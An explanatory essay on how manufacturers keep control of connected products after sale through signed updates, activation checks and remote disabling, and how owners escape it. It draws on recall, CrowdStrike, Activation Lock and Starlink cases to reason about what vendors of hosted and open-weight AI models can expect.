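# Vendor control of products after release, how users escape it, and what this predicts for AI

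## How a manufacturer keeps control of a product it has sold

Vendor control after release is the power that a product's maker, or vendor, keeps over it once customers have it. For most of the twentieth century that power was slight. A refrigerator left the shop with every function it would ever have, and a maker that later found it unsafe could do little more than recall it for repair or withdrawal. Phones, cars, games consoles, televisions and many household appliances now run software and connect to the internet, so vendors can correct them, alter them or switch them off remotely.

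This control can improve safety because a vendor that discovers a dangerous flaw can remotely send a fix to every connected device. Some owners avoid these fixes, however, and others deliberately free their devices from the vendor's control. Many owners also resent the control because the vendor can use it to make changes they would never have chosen. AI companies face a similar problem when a model proves dangerous after its release. Phone and console makers have been trying to control released products for much longer, so their record offers some guide to what AI companies can expect, provided the comparison holds.

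### How a signed update works

Update control is the vendor's ability to change a product's software after users have it. It relies on digital signatures. The vendor keeps a secret number, the private key, and builds a matching public key into the device. The device can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key, but nobody can use the public key to forge one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a design study for hardware with built-in rules on how it can be used, states that consumer devices typically accept new firmware (the software built into hardware) only if the manufacturer has signed it.

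*IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021) describes how firmware is updated on the "internet of things", everyday objects with a network connection. The firmware author prepares the new version and a manifest, a short file that describes the firmware and the devices it fits, then signs the manifest and uploads both to a server. A program called a status tracker notifies the device that a new version exists. The device fetches the manifest, checks the signature and the signer's authority, downloads the firmware and checks that it arrived intact. It then stores the firmware and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that runs before everything else, verifies the firmware again before starting it. Finally, the device reports which version it is running.

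Moran calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", so an attacker who takes over the update process can run their own code on the devices. In critical infrastructure, the organisation operating a device can share this power with the vendor, because the device can require signatures from both before it accepts new firmware.

Old software still has a valid signature even if it has security flaws, so many devices also block rollback, the return to an earlier version. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, an Android phone typically stores a tamper-evident record of the newest version it has run and will not start anything older. Without this protection, an attacker with temporary control of a phone could install an older, weaker version, exploit it to make that control permanent, and then disable updates.

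Apple uses a server to control which versions of its software a device can install. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that a device about to install a system sends the company fingerprints of each part of the software, its chip's unique number and a random value. If the fingerprints match a version that Apple currently permits, the server signs an approval for that one device. The random value helps prevent anyone from saving the approval for later use. Apple can thus withdraw a version it once approved, as it did with iOS 26.1 in December 2025, after iOS 26.2 had fixed two critical flaws. 9to5Mac's *Apple stops signing iOS 26.1, here’s what that means* reported that owners who had updated could no longer go back. Unlike the Android record, which works without a network, Apple's method requires a connection to Apple for every update, but it lets the company decide each time whether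 to permit the version.

### Activation checks, tethers and remote disabling

An activation check is a test that a product must pass, at first use or at intervals, before it will work. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain 2008) gives an example from the early years of music downloads, when a song bought from Apple's iTunes Store could be used on only five registered devices at once. A sixth computer could store the file but not play it, because it would fail the check.

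A tether is a product's continuing need for a service that only the vendor supplies. A smart speaker, for example, sends spoken questions to its maker's servers and is of little use without them. When the vendor withdraws such a service, the product can fail even though its hardware still works, as the Revolv home-automation hub did in 2016.

Remote disabling means switching off a product, or one of its functions, from a distance. In the best-known case, described by Perzanowski and Schultz in *The End of Ownership*, Amazon was in a dispute with a publisher and deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* that customers had already bought for their Kindle e-readers. The customers got a refund.

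### The power to change, to stop and to know

A vendor may be able to change a product it has sold, stop it, or know what it is doing, and can have any of these powers without the others. Apple changed a product in 2003, when it added the iTunes Store to software that people already had on their computers. Amazon stopped one when it deleted copies of *1984* that it had sold. TiVo, which made an early digital video recorder, knew how customers used its product and could calculate that they had replayed one moment of the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show three times as often as any other part of the broadcast.

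A vendor may be able to change a product without learning anything from it, as with a device that takes its updates from a USB stick. Adobe's e-book software, in an example from Perzanowski and Schultz, reported to the company which pages people had read, but that reporting did not itself let Adobe change anything. The power to change a product can also create a way to collect information. Zittrain describes how the FBI had a carmaker reprogram a vehicle's assistance system so that its microphones would pick up conversations inside. The FBI could not have listened this way without the carmaker's remote access to the software.

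The distinction matters for safety because a repair requires the power to change a device, while an emergency halt requires the power to stop it. Without the power to know, a vendor can issue a repair and never find out how many devices still run the faulty version. Moran's status tracker exists partly to record which devices have taken an update.

### What counts as escape

Escape means keeping a product working outside the vendor's control. The product must keep working, so an owner who puts a phone in a drawer has not escaped. The vendor must also lose a power, and any claim of escape should name which one. Someone who declines every update has escaped the vendor's power to change the device, but the vendor may still collect data from it or shut down a service it needs. The escape rate is the share of products in use that are outside the vendor's control at a given time.

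Users escape a manufacturer's control by refusing an update, returning to an old version, altering the product, cutting its connection, or moving to a substitute.

Refusing updates takes the least skill, and vendors counter it with contracts and deadlines. Tusikov (2019), in *Regulation through “bricking”*, quotes the licence of Nest, a maker of smart-home devices, under which updates were automatic and the remedy for owners who did not want them was "to stop using the Product". Deadlines are harder to avoid. If a device needs a new licence every three months, its owner can put off an update for three months at most. Apple's approvals and Android's version record exist to stop owners from returning to an old version. Owners can also change or replace the software so that the vendor's restrictions no longer apply, but Zittrain noted in 2008 that some iPhone updates searched for and erased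 such modifications. Disconnecting the product leaves its software unchanged and stops the vendor from reaching it, but this helps only if the product can work without the connection.

Switching to a substitute fits the definition of escape loosely, because the user keeps the function but not the device. It belongs here because it defeats the vendor's purpose just as thoroughly. In 2007 the film industry introduced a new copy-protection scheme for high-definition discs, and instructions for disabling it on an ordinary PC circulated quickly. Zittrain concluded that strict enforcement works only where open alternatives are not widely available. Substitution also distorts the escape rate, because the rate covers only devices in use and a device drops out when its owner abandons it.

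An owner who never connects the device is a hard case for the definition. Suppose a household buys a smart television, never joins it to the home network and watches broadcasts through the aerial. The vendor cannot send it updates, switch it off or learn what it shows. This still counts as an escape by way of the connection, even if nobody in the house meant to escape anything, because the vendor cannot deliver a safety repair whatever the owner's motive. A smart speaker left unconnected would not work, so its owner would have escaped nothing. Restrictions built in at the factory also stay in force offline. Zittrain calls these "preemption" and observes that they need no further updates as long as the owner cannot easily modify the device.

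Sometimes the vendor abandons the product. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) describes an app for controlling home devices that appeared in April 2019, gathered more than 5,000 installations and received its last update a year later. It stayed in the app stores with known critical flaws. Its users had lost the vendor's protection without doing anything themselves. Including such cases in an escape rate would mix the vendor's neglect with the users' choices.

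### From "tethered appliances" to "The Tethered Economy"

Most of this vocabulary comes from Zittrain's 2008 work. He called devices such as the TiVo, the games console and the iPhone "tethered appliances" because they are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and their vendors can easily change them long after the sale. He granted that remote fixes are useful, but his greatest fear was how governments and courts would use the tether. His main example was a patent case in Texas. TiVo had won against the satellite broadcaster EchoStar, and in August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. The order was practical only because the boxes regularly contacted EchoStar for new software. When Zittrain wrote, the order was stayed and no recorder had been disabled.

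He expected such orders to multiply, to make legal mistakes permanent, and to serve governments that answer to no independent judge. He also feared for "generativity", the ability of open computers to run software that no vendor planned. Yet he conceded that complete removal might be ideal in a few cases, such as leaked medical records and nuclear weapon designs. He hoped for security without lockdown, and for enforcement that would restrain the worst uses without being perfect.

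Critics thought Zittrain's alarm was excessive. Adam Thierer objected on the Technology Liberation Front blog that tethered and open devices can exist side by side. Responding to an earlier version of the argument, the legal scholar David Post had similarly said that adding 500 million locked-down TiVos to 400 million open PCs takes nothing away from the PCs. Zittrain answered that people might stop wanting an open machine at home once the programs they used had moved onto websites.

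Eleven years later, in *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019) worried about control by the seller rather than the state. They wrote about consumer products in general and defined a tethered product as one "persistently linked to the seller". They acknowledged the benefits of connection but feared that automated enforcement would replace legal process and leave buyers captive to one supplier, like visitors to an amusement park. They looked to consumer law for remedies. Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020) lists several, including a right to repair, disclosure of how long a product will last, and a switch to disconnect the tether, which would make one form of escape a legal right.

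### Safety or sales

A useful way to judge a manufacturer's control is to ask who would be harmed if the user escaped it. In 2019 researchers found that the video-call program Zoom had installed a hidden server on Mac computers that let a web link pull people into calls with strangers. Apple responded with a silent, automatic update that removed the server and prevented its return (Grimmelmann 2020). An owner who had escaped that update would have stayed exposed. By contrast, the coffee machine that Keurig released in 2014 would not brew other companies' cheaper coffee, and an owner who got round that lock would have harmed only Keurig's revenue.

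Many cases involve both repairs and commercial changes, because vendors send both through the same channel. In 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple and Samsung after ruling that they had deliberately slowed their phones' operating systems. *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (2026), a study of smart refrigerators, lists the risk that a company may delay updates or degrade an old service to push customers towards a new one.

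*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025), a study of European privacy law, sets out three conditions for a true security update. The update must come in a separate package, it must not change what the software does, and the user must be able to turn off automatic installation. The first two conditions keep commercial changes out of the repair. The third lets the owner refuse the repair, which protects choice but gives up some safety. The study adds that installing updates without consent could be desirable for connected objects whose owners cannot easily give it. By this standard, Apple had a sound safety reason for withdrawing iOS 26.1, but the withdrawal also prevented owners who disliked the new version for unrelated reasons from going back.

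### The same terms for AI

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model runs on servers the vendor controls, and users reach it over a network without ever holding the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Vendors may add safeguards to either kind, meaning training, filters and monitoring intended to stop the model from giving harmful help. An agent is a model joined to agent software, which gives it tools, memory and permissions so that it can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Zittrain had already extended his argument from devices to online services, where a user may be unable to keep an older version once the provider changes what it offers. Hosted models are services of this kind. Downloaded weights are closer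 to the older PC software he contrasted with such services, which people could keep using for years whether or not its maker wanted them to. An agent can combine the two, with agent software on the user's own computer and a model on the vendor's servers.

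## Updates as a safety remedy, and whether they arrive

The power to change a product after its sale makes people safer only if the change arrives and works. A vendor can count the devices that have installed an update more easily than it can learn how many have become safe, and the two numbers can differ widely. The United States has unusually good public figures on car recalls, because manufacturers must report to the government how many vehicles they have repaired.

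### What an update has to achieve

An update makes a fleet of faulty products safe only if it reaches them, is installed, stays in place and fixes the fault. It cannot reach products that are offline, and a company between the vendor and the owner may hold it back. The vendor of an open-weight model has no way to update the copies that users have downloaded. Owners can often postpone or refuse installation, and an installed update fails if the owner returns to the old version or switches off a new safety setting.

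If each share counts only the products that passed the step before, the protected share of the fleet is a simple product:

protected share = share reached × share that install × share that keep it × share cured

To illustrate with made-up numbers, take a million heaters whose software can let them overheat. The update reaches 95% of the heaters, 90% of those install it, 98% of those keep it, and it cures the fault in 80% of those that keep it:

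0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 0.67

The vendor could truthfully announce that 855,000 heaters had installed the update, but only about 670,000 would be safe. Reaching every heater would raise the protected share to 71%, while a fix that worked every time would raise it to 84%. The protected share cannot exceed the smallest of the four numbers, so a vendor gains little by perfecting delivery if the fix is unreliable.

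The formula treats every product as equally dangerous, which is often false. It also treats a fix as either eliminating a risk or doing nothing, although many fixes only lower the risk. For those fixes, the last number is better read as the fraction of accidents the fix prevents. The formula leaves out any harm the update does.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some of the batteries caught fire. In September the company announced a voluntary recall and offered owners a different phone or a full refund. It had also promised to quickly replace faulty phones with safe ones of the same model. Fortune (2016) reported that Samsung had to suspend that promise until the US consumer safety commission approved the replacement. Replacement phones later caught fire too, and Samsung cancelled the model.

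Some owners still kept their phones. Airlines banned the Note 7 from flights, and Samsung sent out an update that limited how far the battery would charge. Samsung announced a limit of 30% for Britain, according to MacRumors' *Samsung to Cap Note7 Battery Charging at 30% in UK* (2016). On 9 December it announced an update that would stop phones in the United States from charging at all. By then, American owners had returned 93% of the phones, according to Rash's *Samsung to Send Out Note7 Software Update to Totally Disable Charging* (2016). Samsung had already disabled the phone in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to Android Authority's *US Note 7 return rate at 93%*.

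Verizon, the largest US carrier, at first refused to send the update to its customers. It argued that some of them had no other phone and would be unable to call for help in an emergency if theirs stopped working. Within a week it agreed to send the update, but not until 5 January 2017. It said it wanted customers to be able to reach family and emergency services during the holidays, and that the vast majority of its Note 7 customers had already replaced their phones. Samsung had released the update on 19 December, so Verizon's customers waited seventeen days. Entrepreneur listed the other carriers' dates as 27 December for T-Mobile, 5 January for AT&T and 8 January for Sprint. The update stopped the phone from charging, so once the battery ran down, the phone worked only while plugged in, according to Android Central's *Verizon rolls out Note 7 update that stops phone from charging*.

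Samsung reported in January 2017 that 96% of the roughly three million phones sold worldwide had been returned. The earlier figure of 93% covered only the United States, so the difference does not show how many phones the shutdown brought in. But most owners gave up the phone before Samsung disabled it in their country, because they had heard that it could catch fire, they could not take it on a plane, and they could get a refund. Remote disabling dealt with the small minority who had kept the phone despite all this.

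Verizon's refusal exposed two weaknesses in the remedy. First, Samsung wrote the update, but Verizon decided whether its customers would get it, and for a while none did. Second, Verizon had a reasonable safety argument. A repair leaves the owner with a working product, but disabling the product replaces one danger with another, and the vendor may know little about who depends on it. Samsung's charge limit was a compromise between repairing the phone and disabling it, since it reduced the risk of fire and still let the owner make a call.

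### Car recalls by software and by hand

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calculates each recall's completion rate by dividing the number of vehicles repaired by the number recalled, excluding from the latter any that were scrapped, exported or stolen. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) analyses 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. About fifteen months after a repair became available, the major manufacturers had repaired 61% of the vehicles.

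For most recalls, the owner has to take the vehicle to a dealer, but federal law does not compel individual owners to go. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), an audit by the investigative office of the US Congress, identifies five main influences on whether they do: the convenience of the repair, how dangerous they think the fault is, whether they know about the recall, whether parts are available, and the vehicle's age. Age matters partly because an old car has often changed hands, so the manufacturer may have the wrong address and the new owner may never visit its dealers. Waiting for a repair also discourages people. NHTSA found that manufacturers repaired roughly 80% of vehicles when a remedy was available within 60 days, but only about half when it took more than a year.

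An over-the-air update removes most of these obstacles because it requires no trip and no spare part. NHTSA officials told the GAO that recalls done this way have very high completion rates because owners have very little to do. They said these recalls were still a small share of the total but growing in number.

Tesla has repaired some faults by software and others by hand, so its figures allow a comparison of the two methods within one manufacturer. One of its largest software recalls changed the controls of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) tracks how many cars received the change. Two other NHTSA reports cover faults in physical parts. *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) covers air bags that could tear, and *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026) covers horn pads that could stop the horn from sounding.

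| Recall | Type of repair | Vehicles recalled | Repaired by the fifth quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot controls | Over the air | 2,031,220 | 98.4% |
| Tesla horn pads | By hand | 91 | 72.5% |
| Tesla air bags | By hand | 487 | 69.8% |
| All recalls by major manufacturers, 2010–2022 | Mostly by hand | Hundreds of millions | 61% |

The air bag and horn recalls are so small that a few dozen owners could change their percentages considerably, but a larger recall fits the same pattern. In July 2023 Tesla recalled more than 15,000 cars with faulty seat belts, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tesla sent service workers to replace or repair the affected belts. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives a rate of 87.4% after eight quarters for what appears to be the same recall. Tesla's five largest recalls in the list all have rates above 96%, while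 its seven smaller ones range from 69% to 89%. However, the list does not give the type of repair, and NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages affect some of them.

The age of the cars makes the Autopilot figure more impressive. Recalls of newer vehicles usually have higher completion rates, and NHTSA reports a rate of 84% for recalls where no vehicle was more than three years old. The Autopilot recall exceeded that rate even though it included cars built as early as 2012. However, NHTSA cannot verify the numbers that manufacturers send it. Tesla also reported that none of the two million cars had been scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of a fleet that old. If some of the cars without the update no longer exist, the true completion rate is slightly higher.

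Recalls that need a mechanic can also have high completion rates if the manufacturer works hard enough. Faulty air bag inflators made by the supplier Takata caused 27 deaths in the United States, and NHTSA required carmakers to make unusual efforts to replace them. The carmakers contacted owners at least monthly and offered towing, loan cars and repairs at home. According to the GAO, they completed almost 80% of the repairs.

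The cars that remained were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007. NHTSA had treated age as one reason to repair a car first, along with long exposure to heat and humidity. The products a recall misses may be the most dangerous, so its completion rate can overstate how much danger it has removed. Over-the-air updates could have the same weakness if the devices they miss are old and rarely connect.

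### What the Autopilot update changed

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, and the driver must supervise it at all times. NHTSA investigated and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023, and Popular Science's *Tesla’s latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US* reported that about two million cars would get the update within days. Tesla had installed it on 89.7% of them by the end of March 2024. The figure rose to 97.6% by September and 98.8% by the end of 2025, leaving 23,728 cars without the update.

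NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the update, which was meant to keep drivers attentive. Tesla made the warnings larger on two of its models. The update also monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic lights and other traffic controls on ordinary roads. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.

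The remaining part addressed confusion over whether the car was steering itself. Autopilot normally took two pulls of a lever to start. If the driver then nudged the wheel by accident, the steering could switch off while the cruise control kept the car moving. Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull. With this option, an accidental nudge switched off both the steering and the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably, which alerted the driver to take over.

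On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests. By early May NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update. Nine cars struck something in their path, six lost control on slippery roads, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

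NHTSA also questioned whether the changes would last. Cars that received the update over the air did not use the single-pull setting unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and the driver could turn it off just as easily, even while driving. A car could therefore count as repaired even if its owner had never used this part of the remedy. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it. Both the owner and the vendor could reduce the share of cars that kept the fix without affecting the completion rate.

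The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed. About 1.8 million cars had it by the end of March, and to judge it by the number of crashes, we would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on and how many crashes would have happened without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage. The camera test result is more troubling because it concerns a direct effect of the update and does not depend on how many people crashed.

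Software may also be unable to fully cure this kind of fault. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can face the road while their minds are elsewhere. In her view, no monitoring technology will "force you to pay attention". If she is right, the cure depends as much on drivers as on software, and making updates more intrusive would bring diminishing returns.

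It is unclear whether NHTSA has since closed the inquiry. Tesla's January 2026 report shows only how many cars have the update. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system, performs in poor visibility. It has since upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, which is a more thorough stage.

Waymo had a similar difficulty with its driverless taxis, where driver error could not be the cause. Its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and it finished updating every affected vehicle on 17 November 2025. Waymo operates its own fleet, so no owner could refuse or undo the update. Yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation occurred after that date, and in 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the remedy. More driving or closer public attention could explain some of the later reports, but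 the fault remained even though every affected car had received the update.

Other software repairs have gone better. In early 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering and sent them a remote fix for the electrical stress that was damaging a circuit board. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its analysis in June 2026. Tesla could trace that fault to a particular electrical cause, whereas the Autopilot and Waymo updates had to improve behaviour across many different road situations, which is much harder to specify and test.

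### When the update is the hazard

The main objection to relying on updates is that a channel that can repair every machine can also break them all. Moran warned that attackers might take over update systems, but a vendor can also do great damage by mistake. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its software on Windows. The file, which contained data for detecting new kinds of attack, made the software read memory it should not have. Because the software ran deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

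CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had failed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so the consequences were far larger than that percentage suggests. Many machines crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after it released the file.

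The failure also shows that a high installation rate can be harmful. The machines that escaped were mainly those switched off or offline while the file was available. Cautious customers had little protection, because they could choose to run a slightly older version of CrowdStrike's program but not older data files, which went to everyone.

The usual answer to this danger is staged release. The vendor sends an update to a small share of machines, watches for problems such as crashes, and extends the release only if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. After the failure, the company promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. Staged release requires the vendor to be able to monitor machines as well as update them,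 because a vendor that cannot see the first machines failing has no reason to stop.

A cautious release takes longer, however. CrowdStrike had sent these files everywhere at once because they helped computers recognise new attacks, and customers remain exposed to those attacks while they wait. A vendor has to weigh the harm of delay against the harm of a bad release. A fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting may justify a trial of only a few hours, while a change to a car's steering deserves a much longer one. The Note 7 update also reached Americans on several different dates, but the carriers chose those dates for their customers' convenience and safety, not to test the software.

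Staged release works best against faults that are common and appear quickly. It would have caught CrowdStrike's error within minutes, but it is a weak test for rare accidents. NHTSA found 20 crashes among nearly two million cars in the months after the Autopilot update. At that rate, a trial on 1% of those cars over the same period would have produced an average of 0.2 crashes, and most likely none. Tesla could have seen no crashes, extended the release, and still known almost nothing about whether the remedy worked. For rare faults, a vendor needs tests before release and evidence that accumulates faster than crashes do, such as how often drivers respond to a warning.

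A device can also keep the previous version of its software and return to it if the new one fails to start. This conflicts with the locks that stop owners and attackers from restoring old software with known flaws. A vendor can reconcile the two by letting the device go back until the new version has run properly for a while, then blocking the old one.

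## Activation checks and dependence on the maker's service

A vendor can also control a product by making it depend on the vendor's permission. The owner of an ordinary car can ignore every update and keep driving, but if the car needed the manufacturer's approval each morning, an owner who avoided all contact with the manufacturer could not drive it. How hard this control is to escape depends on how often the product needs the vendor and for what.

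### Once, at intervals or all the time

A one-time check happens when someone first sets up a product, or sets it up again after erasing it. The device contacts the vendor's server, receives an approval and then works indefinitely without needing another. To escape, a user has to get past this check, either with an approval the vendor would not knowingly have given or with altered software that doesn't need one.

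A repeated check gives the vendor repeated chances to refuse approval. The device holds a licence that expires, and stops working unless the vendor renews it. A user who obtains one false approval will soon need another. To stop needing them, the user has to remove the check from the software, though a later update may put it back.

A live service does part of the product's work. A satellite internet terminal, for example, needs satellites to relay its data, so its owner could remove every lock in its software and still have no connection. Escaping the vendor's control therefore requires finding another network, which is much harder than defeating a check, because a check only blocks something the device can already do. A hosted AI model is an extreme case, since the vendor's servers do nearly all the work.

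The three arrangements also differ in how quickly a vendor can stop products that are already in use. Suppose a vendor stops renewing licences that last T days, and the renewal dates are spread evenly. After t days, the share of products still working is:

share still working = 1 − t/T

If a vendor stopped renewing 90-day licences, two-thirds of the products would still work after 30 days and none after 90, with the average product lasting 45 days. A vendor that relied on a one-time check could not stop any product that had already passed, while one that supplied a live service could stop them all at once. Shorter licences make a shutdown faster but also make products more vulnerable to outages. If licences lasted one day, a two-day failure of the vendor's servers would stop every product.

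Many products combine these arrangements. In 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live, its online gaming service. The consoles could still play games offline because they ran those games themselves, so the ban hurt owners only to the extent that they wanted to play online. A safety shutdown that only cut off a product's online service would not stop any danger the product could pose offline.

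### Windows licences and stolen iPhones

Microsoft uses activation to check that a copy of Windows has a valid licence for the computer it runs on. If the check fails, recent versions keep running but display reminders and lock some settings. An owner who can put up with this has little need to defeat the check.

Software trade groups have published estimates of how much software people use without a licence, but these are weak evidence of how well Windows activation works. They cover many other programs, and the groups' members have an interest in a high figure. The usual method subtracts what companies have sold from an estimate of what people have installed, so a small error in that estimate can change the result a lot. In a hypothetical case where companies have sold 65 programs, an estimate of 100 installed gives an unlicensed share of 35%, but if the true number installed is 90, the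 share is 28%.

There is better evidence on Apple's Activation Lock, because police record thefts whether or not the lock works. Apple introduced it in September 2013 with iOS 7. A thief can erase a locked phone, but Apple will not activate it again without the owner's password. The lock was meant to deter theft by making stolen phones unusable.

Officials in three cities reported large falls in theft. The first column of figures below comes from MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014). The second column comes from NDTV and covers a longer period.

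| City | Reported in June 2014 | Reported in February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | iPhone robberies down 38% | Stolen iPhones down 40% |
| New York | iPhone robberies down 19% | Stolen iPhones down 25% |
| London | Thefts down 24% | Smartphone thefts down by half |

The officials credited the lock, and several were campaigning for laws to require one on every phone. But Fortune (2014) reported that while iPhone robberies in New York fell 19% in the first five months of 2014 from a year earlier, robberies of all kinds fell 10%. The general decline could therefore account for about half of the fall in iPhone robberies.

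Thefts of Samsung devices in New York rose 40% over the same months. Samsung did not offer its own lock until April 2014, so thieves may have switched to phones they could still sell. That would be good evidence that the lock influenced them, but it would also mean that the lock had moved some thefts to other victims. Alternatively, thefts may have risen because more people owned Samsung phones, which the percentages do not account for. PYMNTS later reported that robberies of all mobile phones in New York had fallen 16%, which suggests that any shift between brands was too small to cancel the benefit.

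PYMNTS also pointed out that most of these figures come from a period when owners had to turn the lock on themselves. Apple made it the default only in September 2014. If many iPhones were unprotected, a large fall in theft is a reason to suspect other causes. But a thief usually cannot tell whether a phone is locked before stealing it, so a lock on some iPhones makes all of them less attractive. London's figure is the hardest to credit to Apple because it covers every brand of smartphone.

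The lock probably reduced iPhone theft, though by less than the headline figures. Owners also wanted it to work, an advantage most vendor controls lack. Only thieves and those who bought from them had a reason to escape it.

### The farm machines from Melitopol

Activation Lock takes effect when a thief tries to set up the phone again. A vendor or dealer can also stop a particular machine by remote command. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, in occupied southern Ukraine. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister) reported that the troops moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but then could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The machines' satellite positioning showed where they had gone.

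This account relies heavily on one unnamed contact in Melitopol. DW found some support for it. The dealer had posted about the thefts on Facebook, and Väderstad, the Swedish manufacturer of some of the stolen equipment, commented that the machines had been locked remotely.

The lock stopped the thieves from harvesting with the machines, but it did not recover them. The contact said that the thieves could still sell them for parts, and seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. Some experts told DW that this might be possible. A combine harvester contains everything it needs to cut wheat, so a thief who bypassed the lock would have a complete machine. Some American farmers had already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's programs to get around the manufacturer's restrictions and repair their own tractors. Neither report establishes whether the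 thieves succeeded.

The case is often described as a success for remote disabling, and it was at least some consolation to the dealer. Farmers may see it differently, because the same command could stop a machine they had paid for. DW noted the worry that a company could disable vehicles for any reason.

### Starlink in Myanmar

Customers of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, buy a terminal, a small dish that connects to SpaceX's satellites. SpaceX can still cut any terminal off from its network after the sale.

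Criminal groups in Myanmar run large compounds where workers defraud people around the world online. Many of the compounds near the Thai border used Thai internet connections until Thailand cut them off in February 2025. The groups then used Starlink more. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites data from the International Justice Mission, a charity, which counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight major compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

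In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals. That number is close to the earlier count, but SpaceX may not have cut off nearly all of the scammers, because the count was six months old, covered only eight compounds and came from a period of rapid growth. SpaceX said only that the terminals were "in the vicinity" of suspected scam centres, and The Record could not establish when the company had disabled them (*SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*). The Stimson Center also cites reports that SpaceX missed some terminals at two compounds.

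Some scammers in the hills south of the border town of Myawaddy paid between 100,000 and 300,000 baht for a replacement Starlink terminal, which normally cost about 30,000. After more deactivations and a sharp fall in connection speeds in July 2026, they switched to fibre-optic cable from Myawaddy, according to local sources quoted in Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*. They escaped SpaceX's control only by moving to another network.

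Civilians had fewer alternatives. The military-appointed government has cut phone and internet connections in more than 40% of Myanmar's townships, and many people there rely on Starlink terminals bought abroad and brought in unofficially. In the summer of 2026 SpaceX began to cut off terminals used outside the country where they were registered. Burma News International's *ATOM, Mytel Mobile Services Restored in Payathonzu Following Starlink Shutdown Reports* says the company warned owners to take them back by 17 August or lose service. Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar* reports that 255 civil society groups had asked the company in July to target the scam centres instead.

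More than 20% of the Starlink terminals in Myanmar lost service between June and October, according to Athan, a Myanmar group that campaigns for free expression. Another 120 terminals went offline in the western state of Rakhine in November, according to DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026).

The loss of service may have cost lives. Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026) describes an air attack on the village of Nyaung Pin Lay that killed 11 people, including four children. A resident said that local resistance forces had learned of the attack beforehand and sent a warning online, but it did not arrive in time because the village had no internet. About a month earlier, people in another village had received such a warning and left, and nobody was hurt. The two cases make it plausible that a working terminal would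 have saved the 11, though one resident's account cannot prove it.

SpaceX first shut off terminals near suspected scam centres and later applied a rule based on where owners had registered their terminals. That rule is easier to enforce, because SpaceX can check a terminal's location without knowing what anyone uses it for. But it could cut off a village clinic as well as a scammer, since both may use a terminal registered in another country. The scammers also had the money to lay a cable, so a shutdown meant to stop them could do more lasting harm to the clinic.

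### The registration rule in Ukraine

SpaceX faced the same problem in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's army depends on Starlink for communications and for guiding drones. Russian forces had obtained terminals through other countries, and by the end of 2023 they were using them for fixed communications at the front, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). In December 2025 they began using Starlink to guide attack drones on a large scale. On 26 January 2026 one such drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. A day later, a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, according to The Insider's *No connection*.

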